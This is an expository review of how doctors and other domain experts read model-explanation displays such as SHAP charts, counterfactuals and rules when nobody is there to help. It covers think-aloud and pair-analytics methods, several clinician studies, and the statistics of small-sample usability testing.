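# What domain experts can do with model-explanation tools on their own

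## Model explanations and the people who read them

Model-explanation tools show what a machine-learning model's predictions depend on, usually as a chart, a heatmap or a set of rules. Many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, including the people who built them, but a doctor or an engineer who has to act on a prediction wants some grounds for it.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed a prototype of this kind to fifteen heart-care professionals in Germany. The software uses seven blood values to estimate how likely a patient with chronic heart failure is to deteriorate soon. It shows the risk as a percentage, with a coloured bar chart of "SHAP values" for measurements such as creatinine, a marker of kidney function. One cardiologist with 25 years of practice admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." An interviewer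 was there to explain, and most participants then found the chart intuitive. Twelve of the fifteen ranked it first among three kinds of explanation.

Doctors, meteorologists, energy engineers and other specialists have no interviewer with them on an ordinary working day. What can they do with a model-explanation chart when nobody who knows the model is there to help, and where do they misread it?

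### The main types of explanation

A model here is a program whose settings a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in features of a case, such as age, creatinine and type of chest pain, and outputs a prediction, such as a 45% risk of heart disease. A local explanation describes why the model made one particular prediction, such as why this patient got 45%. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, including which features matter most.

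Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a model's predictions. Its local form shows how much each feature pushed a single prediction up or down. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features, so the scores add up to exactly that difference. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they need not add up to any particular total.

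Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied SHAP and LIME to one heart-disease model and the same low-risk patient. In the SHAP chart, the type of chest pain lowered the risk most, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME gave chest pain only 0.02 and put the absence of angina during exercise first, at 0.13. Both methods worked correctly, but they compute different quantities. Someone who sees only one chart cannot tell that the other puts a different reason first. For this reason, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a display that sets several explanations of one model side by side.

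A saliency heatmap is feature attribution drawn on top of the input. It shows where the evidence lay by colouring the pixels of a scan, or the stretches of a signal, that contributed most to the model's output. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific artefacts on chest X-rays instead of on the disease. A heatmap that highlights the margin of the film but not the lungs would hint at that kind of fault.

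Counterfactual explanations list small changes to a model's inputs that would have produced a different prediction. Haas and colleagues presented theirs as a table of hypothetical blood values. The table doesn't show whether a doctor could or should bring about those values in a patient, which is a medical question.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one patient changes as a single feature varies and everything else stays fixed. The average of the curves for all patients is a partial dependence plot, which is a global explanation. The average can hide differences between patients, as it did in the heart-disease example, where some individual curves for one electrocardiogram measurement were U-shaped and others rose or fell steadily.

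Rule-based explanations consist of if-then statements. Anchors, which Haas and colleagues also tried, finds conditions that are enough for the model to reach a particular prediction. Other methods build the whole model out of weighted rules. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds 1.2 to the risk score if the patient is over 60, has type 4 chest pain and has a flat ST segment (a part of the electrocardiogram trace). Rules resemble the flowcharts clinicians already use, but a large set is hard to read, and one patient may trigger several rules that conflict.

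No single type covers everything a user might want to know. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, worked through four questions that a person might ask about a credit-card application which a model has scored, and marked which explanations can support an answer:

| Question about one applicant | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest effect on this score? | yes | no | no |
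| Did the current value of this feature raise or lower the score? | yes | no | no |
| Would a higher value of this feature raise or lower the score? | no | no | yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a given score? | no | yes | yes |

Explanatory scope is the set of questions that an explanation can validly answer. Charts are not normally labeled with their scope, and people often use them to answer questions outside it.

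### A SHAP value worked by hand

Suppose a model uses only two features, creatinine and age. Without any information about a patient, the best guess at the model's output is its average over all patients, say 20%. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls this the base value. Knowing only the patient's creatinine raises the expected prediction to 30%, and knowing only their age raises it to 25%. Knowing both gives the model's actual prediction for this patient, 45%.

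How much of the 25-point rise belongs to creatinine? That depends on which feature comes first. If creatinine does, it adds 10 points (from 20 to 30) and age then adds 15. If age comes first, it adds 5 points and creatinine then adds 20. SHAP takes the average over the two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{creatinine}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 20) = 15, \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(15 + 5) = 10.$$

The two scores sum to 25, the full distance from 20% to 45%. For any number of features the rule is

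$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way of dividing up a prediction that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more.

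Each added feature doubles the number of subsets in the sum, and thirty features have more than a billion, so software generally estimates the scores. Some estimation methods assume that the features vary independently, but blood values from one person seldom do. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that correlated features can make the resulting charts misleading.

The chart in this example would show two bars, 15 points for creatinine and 10 for age, and would leave out a good deal of information. Separately, creatinine adds 10 points and age adds 5. The remaining 10 points appear only when both are known, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two bars without marking them as shared. If the creatinine result were missing and age were still known, the prediction would fall from 45% to 25%, a drop of 20 points rather than the 15 shown. The bars also describe associations that the model has learned,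 so they don't show whether treating the patient's kidneys would lower the risk.

### Domain experts, practitioners and lay users

Three groups of people read these charts. Domain experts, such as the cardiologists above, know the field where the model is used but may not have training in machine learning. Machine-learning practitioners build or test models and know how the explanation methods work, but may know little about heart failure. Lay users have neither kind of expertise.

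The gap between the first two groups appears when one hands a model to the other. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. But the list doesn't show what the decision-makers who receive it want to know, which is why one variable outranks another, what a feasible intervention would do to the prediction, and whether the data hold up under all operating conditions.

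Some evidence suggests that results from one group of people can't safely be applied to another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine studies found the bias, and the four that did not all had domain experts working on tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the questions they answered, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Where experts on familiar tasks did show the bias, it was weaker. The studies also differed in their tasks and in what participants stood to gain, so expertise may not be the whole cause. Still, a designer who used the crowd-worker results to predict how hospital staff would behave would probably expect too much blind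 trust.

Experts also have expectations that lay users lack. In the study by Haas and colleagues, ten of the fifteen professionals said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. Such knowledge can help experts notice when a model relies on the wrong measurement, but it might also make a chart seem right because it looks familiar.

Studies of model explanations often omit the participant details needed to sort results by group. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed 121 user studies and found that only 34 reported what participants knew about AI and 57 what they knew about the field in question. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found a similar gap across 116 groups of participants. For most groups, the original studies did not specify any knowledge of machine learning, and only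 nine groups demonstrably knew about both machine learning and healthcare. A "clinician" in these studies may therefore have anything from no experience with SHAP charts to experience making them.

### How often anyone tests with people

The usual vocabulary for such tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguished three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part; a typical exercise is to predict the model's output from the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind most appropriate for types of model already validated in experiments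 with people. At the application-grounded level, they also wanted studies to measure, as a comparison, how well human-written explanations help other people with the same task, but few later studies do this.

Researchers still use these labels. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an application-grounded study and a human-grounded one. In the first, doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin disease with a model as a second opinion. In the second, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played Blackjack. Haas and colleagues had aimed for the application-grounded level but concluded that they fell short, because their prototype was not in service and no participant was treating a patient with it.

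Scores computed without people could replace user studies if they predicted what people understand. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using 200 participants and an artificial task in which domain knowledge could not help. Participants saw a curve with a highlighted region and predicted how a simulated AI would classify it, first in 20 practice rounds with feedback and then in 20 rounds without. The researchers varied faithfulness, meaning how accurately the highlighting reflected what the AI used, from 100% down to 55%. Participants did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even at 100%, only some participants predicted well above chance. Raising a faithfulness score by a few points may therefore make no difference to the reader.

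Few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of these by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 didn't include a human evaluation, and 128 did, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

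That figure is best taken as a lower bound. The search terms left out the common phrase "user study", and they would have missed the abstract by Haas and colleagues, which mentions interviews with healthcare professionals but no "users". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. Narrower counts are higher, but tests with the intended readers are still the exception. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had tested with users, and Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

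Many of the 128 papers recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Some had only two or three domain experts, and thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable. Even when a tool is in daily use, researchers may not test whether people understand its explanations. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters after an hour of training, but nobody checked whether the nurses had interpreted them correctly.

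## What counts as unaided use, and how sessions observe it

To judge from a study whether experts can use explanation tools alone, a reader has to know how much help the participants had. The nurses who looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters had an hour of training first, and the cardiologists who talked to Haas and colleagues could ask an interviewer what a SHAP value was. Neither group was in the position of a doctor reading a SHAP chart on a night shift with nobody to ask.

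### Grades of help

Unaided use means working with only the tool and its written instructions. Researchers give other kinds of help, listed here roughly from least help to most.

| Help the participant gets | Example with a SHAP chart | Unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | A doctor opens the chart and reads it | yes |
| Written instructions | A caption or manual page explains the bars | yes |
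| A walkthrough beforehand | Someone demonstrates the chart, then leaves the doctor to work | no |
| Answers on request | Someone explains a bar when the doctor asks | no |
| Steering during the task | Someone suggests which bar to look at next | no |
| A mediator at the controls | Someone else operates the tool while the doctor asks questions | no |

Use still counts as unaided when the user has written instructions, but not when someone explains the tool, because every later user can be given the same instructions, while a person has to be there each time. The ranking of types of help is only approximate, since an hour's demonstration may help a doctor more than answering a single question does.

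Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a cardiologist asks what the numbers under a SHAP chart mean, and the facilitator (the researcher who runs the session) replies that bars pointing right show factors that raise the estimated risk. A doctor who doesn't know this can't read the chart, so whatever the cardiologist does afterwards depends on help from a person. The session would still count as unaided if the designers had printed the same sentence under the axis. The researchers can keep the tasks completed before the question as unaided results, print the sentence on the chart, and test the new version on other people.

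Recorded teaching is another borderline case. The clinicians in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer predictions, got an educational video about SHAP bar plots and a ten-question form. Some questions tested whether they could identify the most important feature for an example patient, or the features that raised the predicted survival. This counts as a walkthrough beforehand, although a hospital could include the same video with the software so that nobody had to teach the lesson in person. Even then, the results would apply only to clinicians who had watched the video, and busy clinicians might well skip it.

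Helping to design a tool counts as help in using it. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a display for comparing versions of a system that answers questions by searching documents. Two of the four evaluators had already taken part in the discussions that set the tool's requirements. All four had a 15-minute introduction with a live demonstration, and the researchers then guided them through two case studies for half an hour. All four gave the tool full marks for being easy to learn, but its makers had taught them to use it. They were also AI practitioners, so the study has little bearing on doctors or engineers.

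The complaints from that study deserve more weight than the praise, because help usually turns failures into successes and seldom does the reverse. Even with this much help, one of the two returning evaluators still found the tool's names for different kinds of failure confusing, so an unaided user probably would too.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work, so a researcher can follow how a doctor, for example, reads a chart. If the doctor read it in silence and gave the wrong answer, the researcher couldn't tell where the reading went wrong.

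Many psychologists used to dismiss such talk as introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that it can serve as evidence, provided that researchers have a theory of how people produce it. In their account, people can report what they are attending to at the moment because it is still in short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of talk:

- At level 1, people speak words they already have in mind, such as a number they are carrying in a sum.
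- At level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, such as the shape of a curve.
- At level 3, they have to do extra thinking before they can speak. They may have to filter their thoughts for one kind of content, or work out something they would not normally attend to, such as their own motives.

Only level 3, in which people explain their thoughts, should change how they do the task. A cardiologist who mutters "creatinine, long red bar, so that's pushing it up" is voicing thoughts, while one who tells the researcher "I relied on creatinine because it reflects kidney function" is explaining them and may have come up with the reason only when asked.

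Timing matters for the same reason. After a long series of tasks, people remember little of what they thought during each one, so when a researcher asks how they did the tasks, they tend to piece together a general account. Ericsson and Simon traced many inaccurate reports to questions about things people had never attended to and so had to guess at. A doctor who explains after a session why a chart seemed trustworthy might give a sensible reason that played no part in the judgment.

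A session starts with instructions to concentrate on the task and say every thought aloud, without explaining anything to anyone. Participants then practice, because many people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) suggests a mental multiplication such as 24 × 36. Someone thinking aloud properly says fragments like "carry the 2" and "fourteen" rather than explaining how to multiply.

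During the task, the facilitator says almost nothing. Smith, Zhang and MacLellan (2022), in *Do It Like the Doctor*, recorded two doctors as they looked for collapsed lungs in ultrasound videos. They wanted to use the doctors' knowledge in designing a diagnostic model. The first session, of six videos, was practice. The researchers spoke only to ask a doctor to continue after a silence of more than three to five seconds, and they saved their questions about terms for the end.

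Afterwards the researchers transcribe the recording and code it, which means labelling each passage by what it is about, such as "misreads direction of bar" or "asks for missing data". In thematic coding they then group the labels into broader themes. Ideally two people label the same transcripts separately and compare results, since one may hear confusion where the other hears a joke. Cutler, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced Think-Aloud Studies*, surveyed 67 think-aloud studies of data visualisations and found that 57 had transcripts but only ten had fully coded them. The rest used the transcripts for quotations, which can show that somebody had a problem but not how many others had it.

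### Whether talking changes performance

Thinking aloud seems, on average, not to affect accuracy. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, each comparing people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. The effect of thinking aloud on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts raised performance. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the number of studies is large.

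Across ten studies, the usability consultancy MeasuringU found that people who thought aloud took 20% longer on the tasks they completed (337 seconds versus 279). Times from think-aloud sessions are therefore a poor guide to how long a doctor working silently would need.

Charts may be an exception to the finding on accuracy. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students six line graphs with three variables each. Students who first studied each graph in silence interpreted more of them correctly than students who thought aloud. Ali and Peebles also had one extra group think aloud with nobody else in the room, and another think aloud and then summarise what they had understood. Both scored closer to the think-aloud group than to the silent one, which suggests that neither the presence of an onlooker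 nor the chance to summarise explains the gap.

This is a small experiment, with fifteen students per group, set against a large body of others. Still, reading a line graph is more like reading a SHAP chart than multiplying 24 by 36 is. Talking may cause some of the mistakes researchers record in think-aloud sessions on explanation charts.

Participants disagree about how thinking aloud affects them. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026), 44 university employees thought aloud while they spent half an hour searching the web for information on the connection between the gut and the brain. Afterwards, they described seven bad effects of talking and fourteen good ones. Eight people said it divided their attention, five said it helped them focus, and five said it made them check whether they had understood.

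### When a facilitator's question becomes help

Explaining tends to improve performance, so a facilitator who asks for explanations may be helping without stating any facts. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which students who were prompted to explain material to themselves understood it better than students who weren't. The same could happen to a doctor reading a chart. "Why do you think that bar is red?" draws attention to the bar, implies that its colour matters, and makes the doctor work out a reason. "Are you sure?" is worse, because most people take it to mean they have made a mistake. Choi and Arguello used "Please keep talking", which has none of these effects.

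Some usability researchers prefer to ask questions because they learn more about a design from the answers. According to earlier research that Cutler and colleagues review, sessions with such an interactive facilitator take longer and have higher completion rates. That is a reasonable trade-off when the aim is to improve a tool, but the extra completions are a measurement error when the aim is to find out whether people can use it unaided.

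Readers can't tell from the label "think-aloud" how much a facilitator said. Olmsted-Hawala, Murphy and colleagues, in *Think-aloud protocols*, compared three styles that go by that name: traditional, speech-communication and coaching. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey of usability professionals, describes a gap between Ericsson and Simon's theory and what testers do. A study of unaided use should therefore print its prompts word for word and report every departure from them.

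### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, closely followed the classic think-aloud procedure to study a model explanation. Their study is now of historical interest because it tested a mock-up of a prototype, but they reported the prompts and steps in enough detail to examine.

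The model estimated the risk of relapse for people with early-stage lung cancer. The developers built it with records from 1,348 patients, and it was right for 68% of 200 patients held back for testing. Next to the risk score, the display explained the prediction by listing two or three "influential examples", which were earlier patients whose records had influenced it.

The researchers invited twenty oncologists, all of whom had used the record system at the Madrid hospital where the tool would run. Eleven agreed, and the researchers later dropped one who had helped develop the model. The remaining ten, seven women and three men, were between 35 and 45.

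Each session was a video call of 13 to 18 minutes. The oncologists first practised thinking aloud, for instance about which shoes they had put on that morning. The researchers told them which remarks were thoughts ("It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes") and which were analyses of their thoughts. A one-minute video then explained the system's purpose, but not the algorithm or the items on the screen.

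After that, the oncologists saw two still images of the interface. For a straightforward patient, they saw the risk score alone and then the score with its explanation. For a more complicated patient, they saw everything at once. At each stage of the first case, the facilitator briefly described what had appeared and asked what they were thinking. The oncologists then answered five either-or questions, such as whether the system was confusing, and two more about whether they would use it and recommend it.

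Two researchers separately annotated half of the transcripts, agreed on a set of codes with a senior colleague, and went through all the transcripts together. They arrived at five themes:

- **A gap between concept and execution.** The oncologists liked the idea of predicting relapse, but seven of the ten said that the explanation confused or misled them. Only three understood why other patients were on the screen.
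- **Visibility of the process.** Some thought that the score came from the two or three patients shown, not from the whole database. Some also assumed that the system was only repeating information from the medical records, without any analysis of its own.
- **Credibility.** A bare score of 61% didn't persuade most of them. The examples helped some, but one oncologist rejected the comparison for the complicated patient because the treatment and surgery had been different.
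- **Usefulness.** Four found the system useful as it stood. Six couldn't see it fitting into their working day, though four of those six would use it with changes.
- **Frozen or dynamic.** Several wanted a calculator in which they could change the treatment and watch the risk respond.

The most informative result here is the belief that a prediction rested on two or three patients. A satisfaction questionnaire would probably have missed it, because someone with that belief could still rate the screen as clear. The display showed that the score drew on more than a thousand patients, but the prominent examples gave a different impression.

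These sessions come close to unaided use in how little help participants received. The video described only the system's purpose, and the facilitator didn't teach anyone to read the explanation. However, when the examples appeared, the facilitator said, "This information is about the same patient," although much of it concerned other patients. The prompt was presumably meant to be neutral, but it could have added to the confusion that the study then recorded.

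The oncologists had no task with a right answer, so the count of seven rests on their own reports of confusion, not on a score. They had fifteen minutes with two still images and couldn't click on anything, so the study shows first reactions, not how a doctor would read the display after a month. No group saw a different explanation, such as a SHAP chart, so the study can't show whether examples are more confusing than the alternatives. Anjara and colleagues add that all ten oncologists worked in the same department and might have talked to each other, and that most spoke English in the sessions although they normally worked in Spanish.

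They also concluded that thinking aloud had produced more useful information than months of earlier meetings to gather requirements. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair because the meetings involved two oncologists and took place early in development, while the later participants had a finished screen to criticise.

Newer sessions use the same method on displays that contain more text. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), three primary care physicians and two neurologists thought aloud while using a system that looks for signs of cognitive impairment in speech. The system colours each word of a transcript by its SHAP value and adds a report written by a language model. None of the five had worked on the model or its earlier validation. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures how easy people find an interface to use, not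 whether they read it correctly.

### Sessions with nobody else present

The surest way to prevent a facilitator from helping is to run the session without one, but researchers rarely do this. In the survey by Cutler and colleagues, researchers ran 66 of the 67 studies live. In the other study, experts recorded themselves over a month at times they chose.

Cutler and colleagues built CrowdAloud, software that records a participant's voice in a web browser, transcribes it, and logs each action so that researchers can replay the session. To test it, they gave the same interactive charts to two groups. Eleven computer-science students came to a laboratory, and 41 people recruited online worked alone. Ten of the laboratory recordings and 39 of the online recordings were usable.

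People in the online group kept talking without anyone to remind them. They spoke 1,088 words on average, compared with 868 in the laboratory group, a difference that could be chance. On questions with a definite answer, the online group got 65% right and the laboratory group 75%. The laboratory group may have scored higher because someone was there to give a walkthrough and answer questions, or because all its members were computer-science students.

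The two groups differed more in what they were willing to criticise. The online participants made 38 negative comments about the interface and the laboratory participants made three. That is about one comment per person online and 0.3 in the laboratory, a roughly threefold difference. The laboratory participants may have held back partly out of politeness. The tool lagged when people dragged a selection quickly, and several online participants complained about this, but none of the laboratory participants did, even though the experimenter saw several of them run into it. Doctors who test a colleague's prototype face to face may hold back in the same way.

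A second experiment compared speech with typing. Nineteen people judged whether they trusted a series of charts, speaking their answers for half the charts and typing them for the other half. They made 182 observations in speech and 114 in text, and speaking took less time. An explanation study that collects only typed comments would therefore probably miss some of what its participants noticed.

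Working alone has its own drawbacks. In the first online study, 46 people gave up and 41 finished. Those who gave up may have disliked talking to a computer or been unable to get the microphone to work, so those who finished may not be typical. Nobody can ask a follow-up question either. Cutler and colleagues didn't test the software on domain experts, but they expect it to suit people who struggle to find a free hour during the working day.

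### Pair analytics

Pair analytics does the opposite and deliberately adds a second person to the session. A subject-matter expert works on a problem with a tool expert, who knows the software. The two have to talk to get anything done, so researchers can study their conversation without anyone reminding them to speak.

Benk, Weibel and colleagues (2022), in *Is It My Turn?*, used the method to study nine pairs who examined a model for approving loans. In each pair, an industry professional stood in for a bank's risk officer and a university student for the machine-learning engineer. All of them had at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Both partners wore augmented-reality headsets that showed them the same cloud of predictions floating above a table. In one counterfactual task, they had to find the highest age at which a particular customer would still get a loan if everything else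 stayed the same.

The researchers coded the video recordings for how the partners directed each other's attention, where their joint work paused, and how they moved from one step to the next. In most pairs the professional decided what to do next and the student carried it out. Students manipulated the display alone for an average of 10 minutes and professionals for 4.6, and the partners switched control about eight times per session.

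Benk and colleagues describe pair analytics as less invasive than thinking aloud because no researcher interrupts. By Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, though, it should change people's thinking more, because the subject-matter expert and the tool expert have to explain themselves to each other, and such explaining tends to improve performance. The method is well suited to finding out what an expert wants to ask of a model and how the pair reaches a shared interpretation, but it can't show what the expert would have done alone. If the tool expert mentions that a bar points the wrong way, the pair gets the right answer, and the recording can't show whether the subject-matter expert would have noticed.

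### What a handful of sessions can establish

Expert time is scarce, and samples are small. In the survey by Cutler and colleagues, the median study had ten participants, and the median study with experts had seven. Even if all seven experts read a chart correctly, that is only limited evidence that a hospital's other doctors will.

Suppose that a share $p$ of all doctors would misread the chart. If the sessions are independent, the chance that none of $n$ participants misreads it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

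$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Sessions, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three perfect sessions are thus compatible with a chart that most doctors would misread. Adding tasks doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty depends on the number of people. The two doctors whom Smith and colleagues recorded diagnosed all twelve ultrasound videos correctly, but the upper bound on the share of such doctors who would make at least one mistake on the set is still 78%.

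Small samples are much better for finding problems. If a difficulty affects a share $p$ of doctors, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sessions is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a difficulty that affects 30% of doctors, that chance is 83% with five sessions and 97% with ten. A designer who wants a list of things to fix can therefore learn a lot from a week of interviews, and one clear misreading proves that the chart can be misread that way.

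A small study can easily miss rarer difficulties. Anjara and colleagues judged after six calls that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new ideas. But a misunderstanding that affects one oncologist in ten has a 53% chance of not appearing in six calls and a 35% chance of not appearing in ten.

Measuring how common a problem is takes far more people than finding it. Seven of the ten oncologists were confused, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the share of all oncologists who would be. The developers had good reason to redesign the display, but they couldn't tell whether it would confuse a third of oncologists or nearly all of them. Even that range assumes the ten were independent and represented oncologists in general, but they shared a department and regular meetings. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points,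 the researchers would have needed about 80 oncologists, preferably from many hospitals.

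## Which tasks domain experts complete on their own

Studies often use "understandable" both for explanations that experts can read and for explanations they can act on, so the results are easier to interpret when sorted by task. For example, a cardiologist may be able to read "15 points" off the creatinine bar of a SHAP chart, but deciding to phone the patient because of that bar requires much more understanding.

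### Five tasks

| Task | Example for a heart-failure patient | What the reader needs besides the display |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a value off the display | How many points does creatinine add to the risk? | The meaning of the axis and the colours |
| Naming the most influential features | Which three blood values matter most here? | The same, and how to rank the bars |
| Relating two displays | A rule mentions sodium, but sodium has a short bar. Do they conflict? | How the software computes each display |
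| Saying why the model made the prediction | Why is the risk 83% and not 40%? | How the features combine inside the model |
| Choosing an action | Should someone call this patient today? | Medical knowledge, and some idea of whether the model is right |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. Choosing an action is a special case, because an expert can do it without the display. A cardiologist who ignores the chart and calls the patient based on the blood values may well be right. A correct decision therefore doesn't show that the expert read the chart, and researchers need a comparison with people who saw no explanation before they can conclude that the chart helped.

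### Ratings and right answers

Researchers can ask people to rate how well they understood an explanation, or test them with questions that have right answers. Ratings are quicker to collect, and they make up most of the evidence for doctors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Of the 33 that measured understanding directly, 25 reported a good result, typically from ratings of clarity, although some used structured tasks. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists tested on six types of AI output often overestimated how much they had understood.

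A comparison by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, shows what ratings can and can't establish. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, half of them specialists in infectious diseases and half in emergency medicine, each looked at ten real patients who had arrived with COVID-19. Software predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The clinicians saw three explanations for every patient:

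- a SHAP chart;
- a small decision tree, which a method called AraucanaXAI fits to cases similar to the patient's;
- a Bayesian network, which is a separate model that represents how the features depend on one another as a diagram of linked probabilities.

Before using the explanations, they had watched a recorded video about the prediction task and how to interpret each explanation. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 6 the statements that they found it intuitively understandable and that it helped them make a proper decision about the patient. Bergomi and colleagues call these qualities understandability and actionability.

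SHAP got the highest ratings on both and the Bayesian network got the lowest. When they had to pick the most suitable explanation, infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud while filling in the questionnaire, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. That doctor and a colleague from infectious diseases spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree, and they often skipped the network. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the video hadn't explained the network well enough, which would partly explain its low ratings.

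Doctors who found an explanation clear generally also found it useful, with an overall correlation above 0.45. For emergency doctors looking at decision trees, the correlation was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two doctors, one from each specialty, rated each patient's explanations. None of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement, so how clear an explanation seems apparently depends a lot on the doctor.

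The study's design could not show whether a doctor who gave a SHAP chart full marks knew which bar was the longest. The doctors did say whether they agreed with each prediction. They agreed with 86%, although the researchers had picked the cases so that half the predictions differed from what the hospital had done. The doctors therefore accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, and more if they rejected any correct ones.

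### Reading a value off the display

There is little scored evidence on the simplest task. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports an anonymous survey of 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning and data analysis. Participants received standard instructions for reading a set of plots, then answered multiple-choice questions about how much a feature contributed to the prediction for a particular input and how the prediction would change if the input did. Even with these instructions and the better of two displays, they got only 54% right on tasks with real-world data. The score combines both kinds of question, and the participants were not specialists in the field the data came from, but the survey is much closer to unaided use than an interview is.

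Haas and colleagues gave more help to their fifteen participants, who were twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist. The participants had between one and 43 years of experience, and eight had never used AI at work. Two researchers, one of whom had helped develop the prototype, interviewed them in German for 27 to 43 minutes each.

Every participant saw a prediction for the same patient, explained by a SHAP chart, a counterfactual table and an Anchors rule. The researchers varied the order of the explanations between interviews and briefly explained how to read each one before asking about it. They asked open questions about seven qualities, including comprehension, level of detail, usefulness and trust, then had each participant rank the three explanations. Two researchers coded the comments as positive or negative. The study therefore measured what professionals thought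 of the explanations after a short orientation, and none of its questions had right answers.

Even with the introduction, several participants couldn't make sense of the labels and units on the SHAP axis. Seven of the fifteen made at least one comment that the researchers coded as misunderstanding the chart or being unsure about it. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion. Only a few wanted a detailed explanation of SHAP values. Haas and colleagues concluded that doctors need practical instructions for reading the display, but not the theory behind it.

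That seems reasonable, but the explanation came from a person who could see which part had confused the participants. Nobody tested whether a sentence printed under the axis would work as well. The participants' own reports are the only evidence that the confusion had gone, since nobody asked them to read a value off the chart afterwards.

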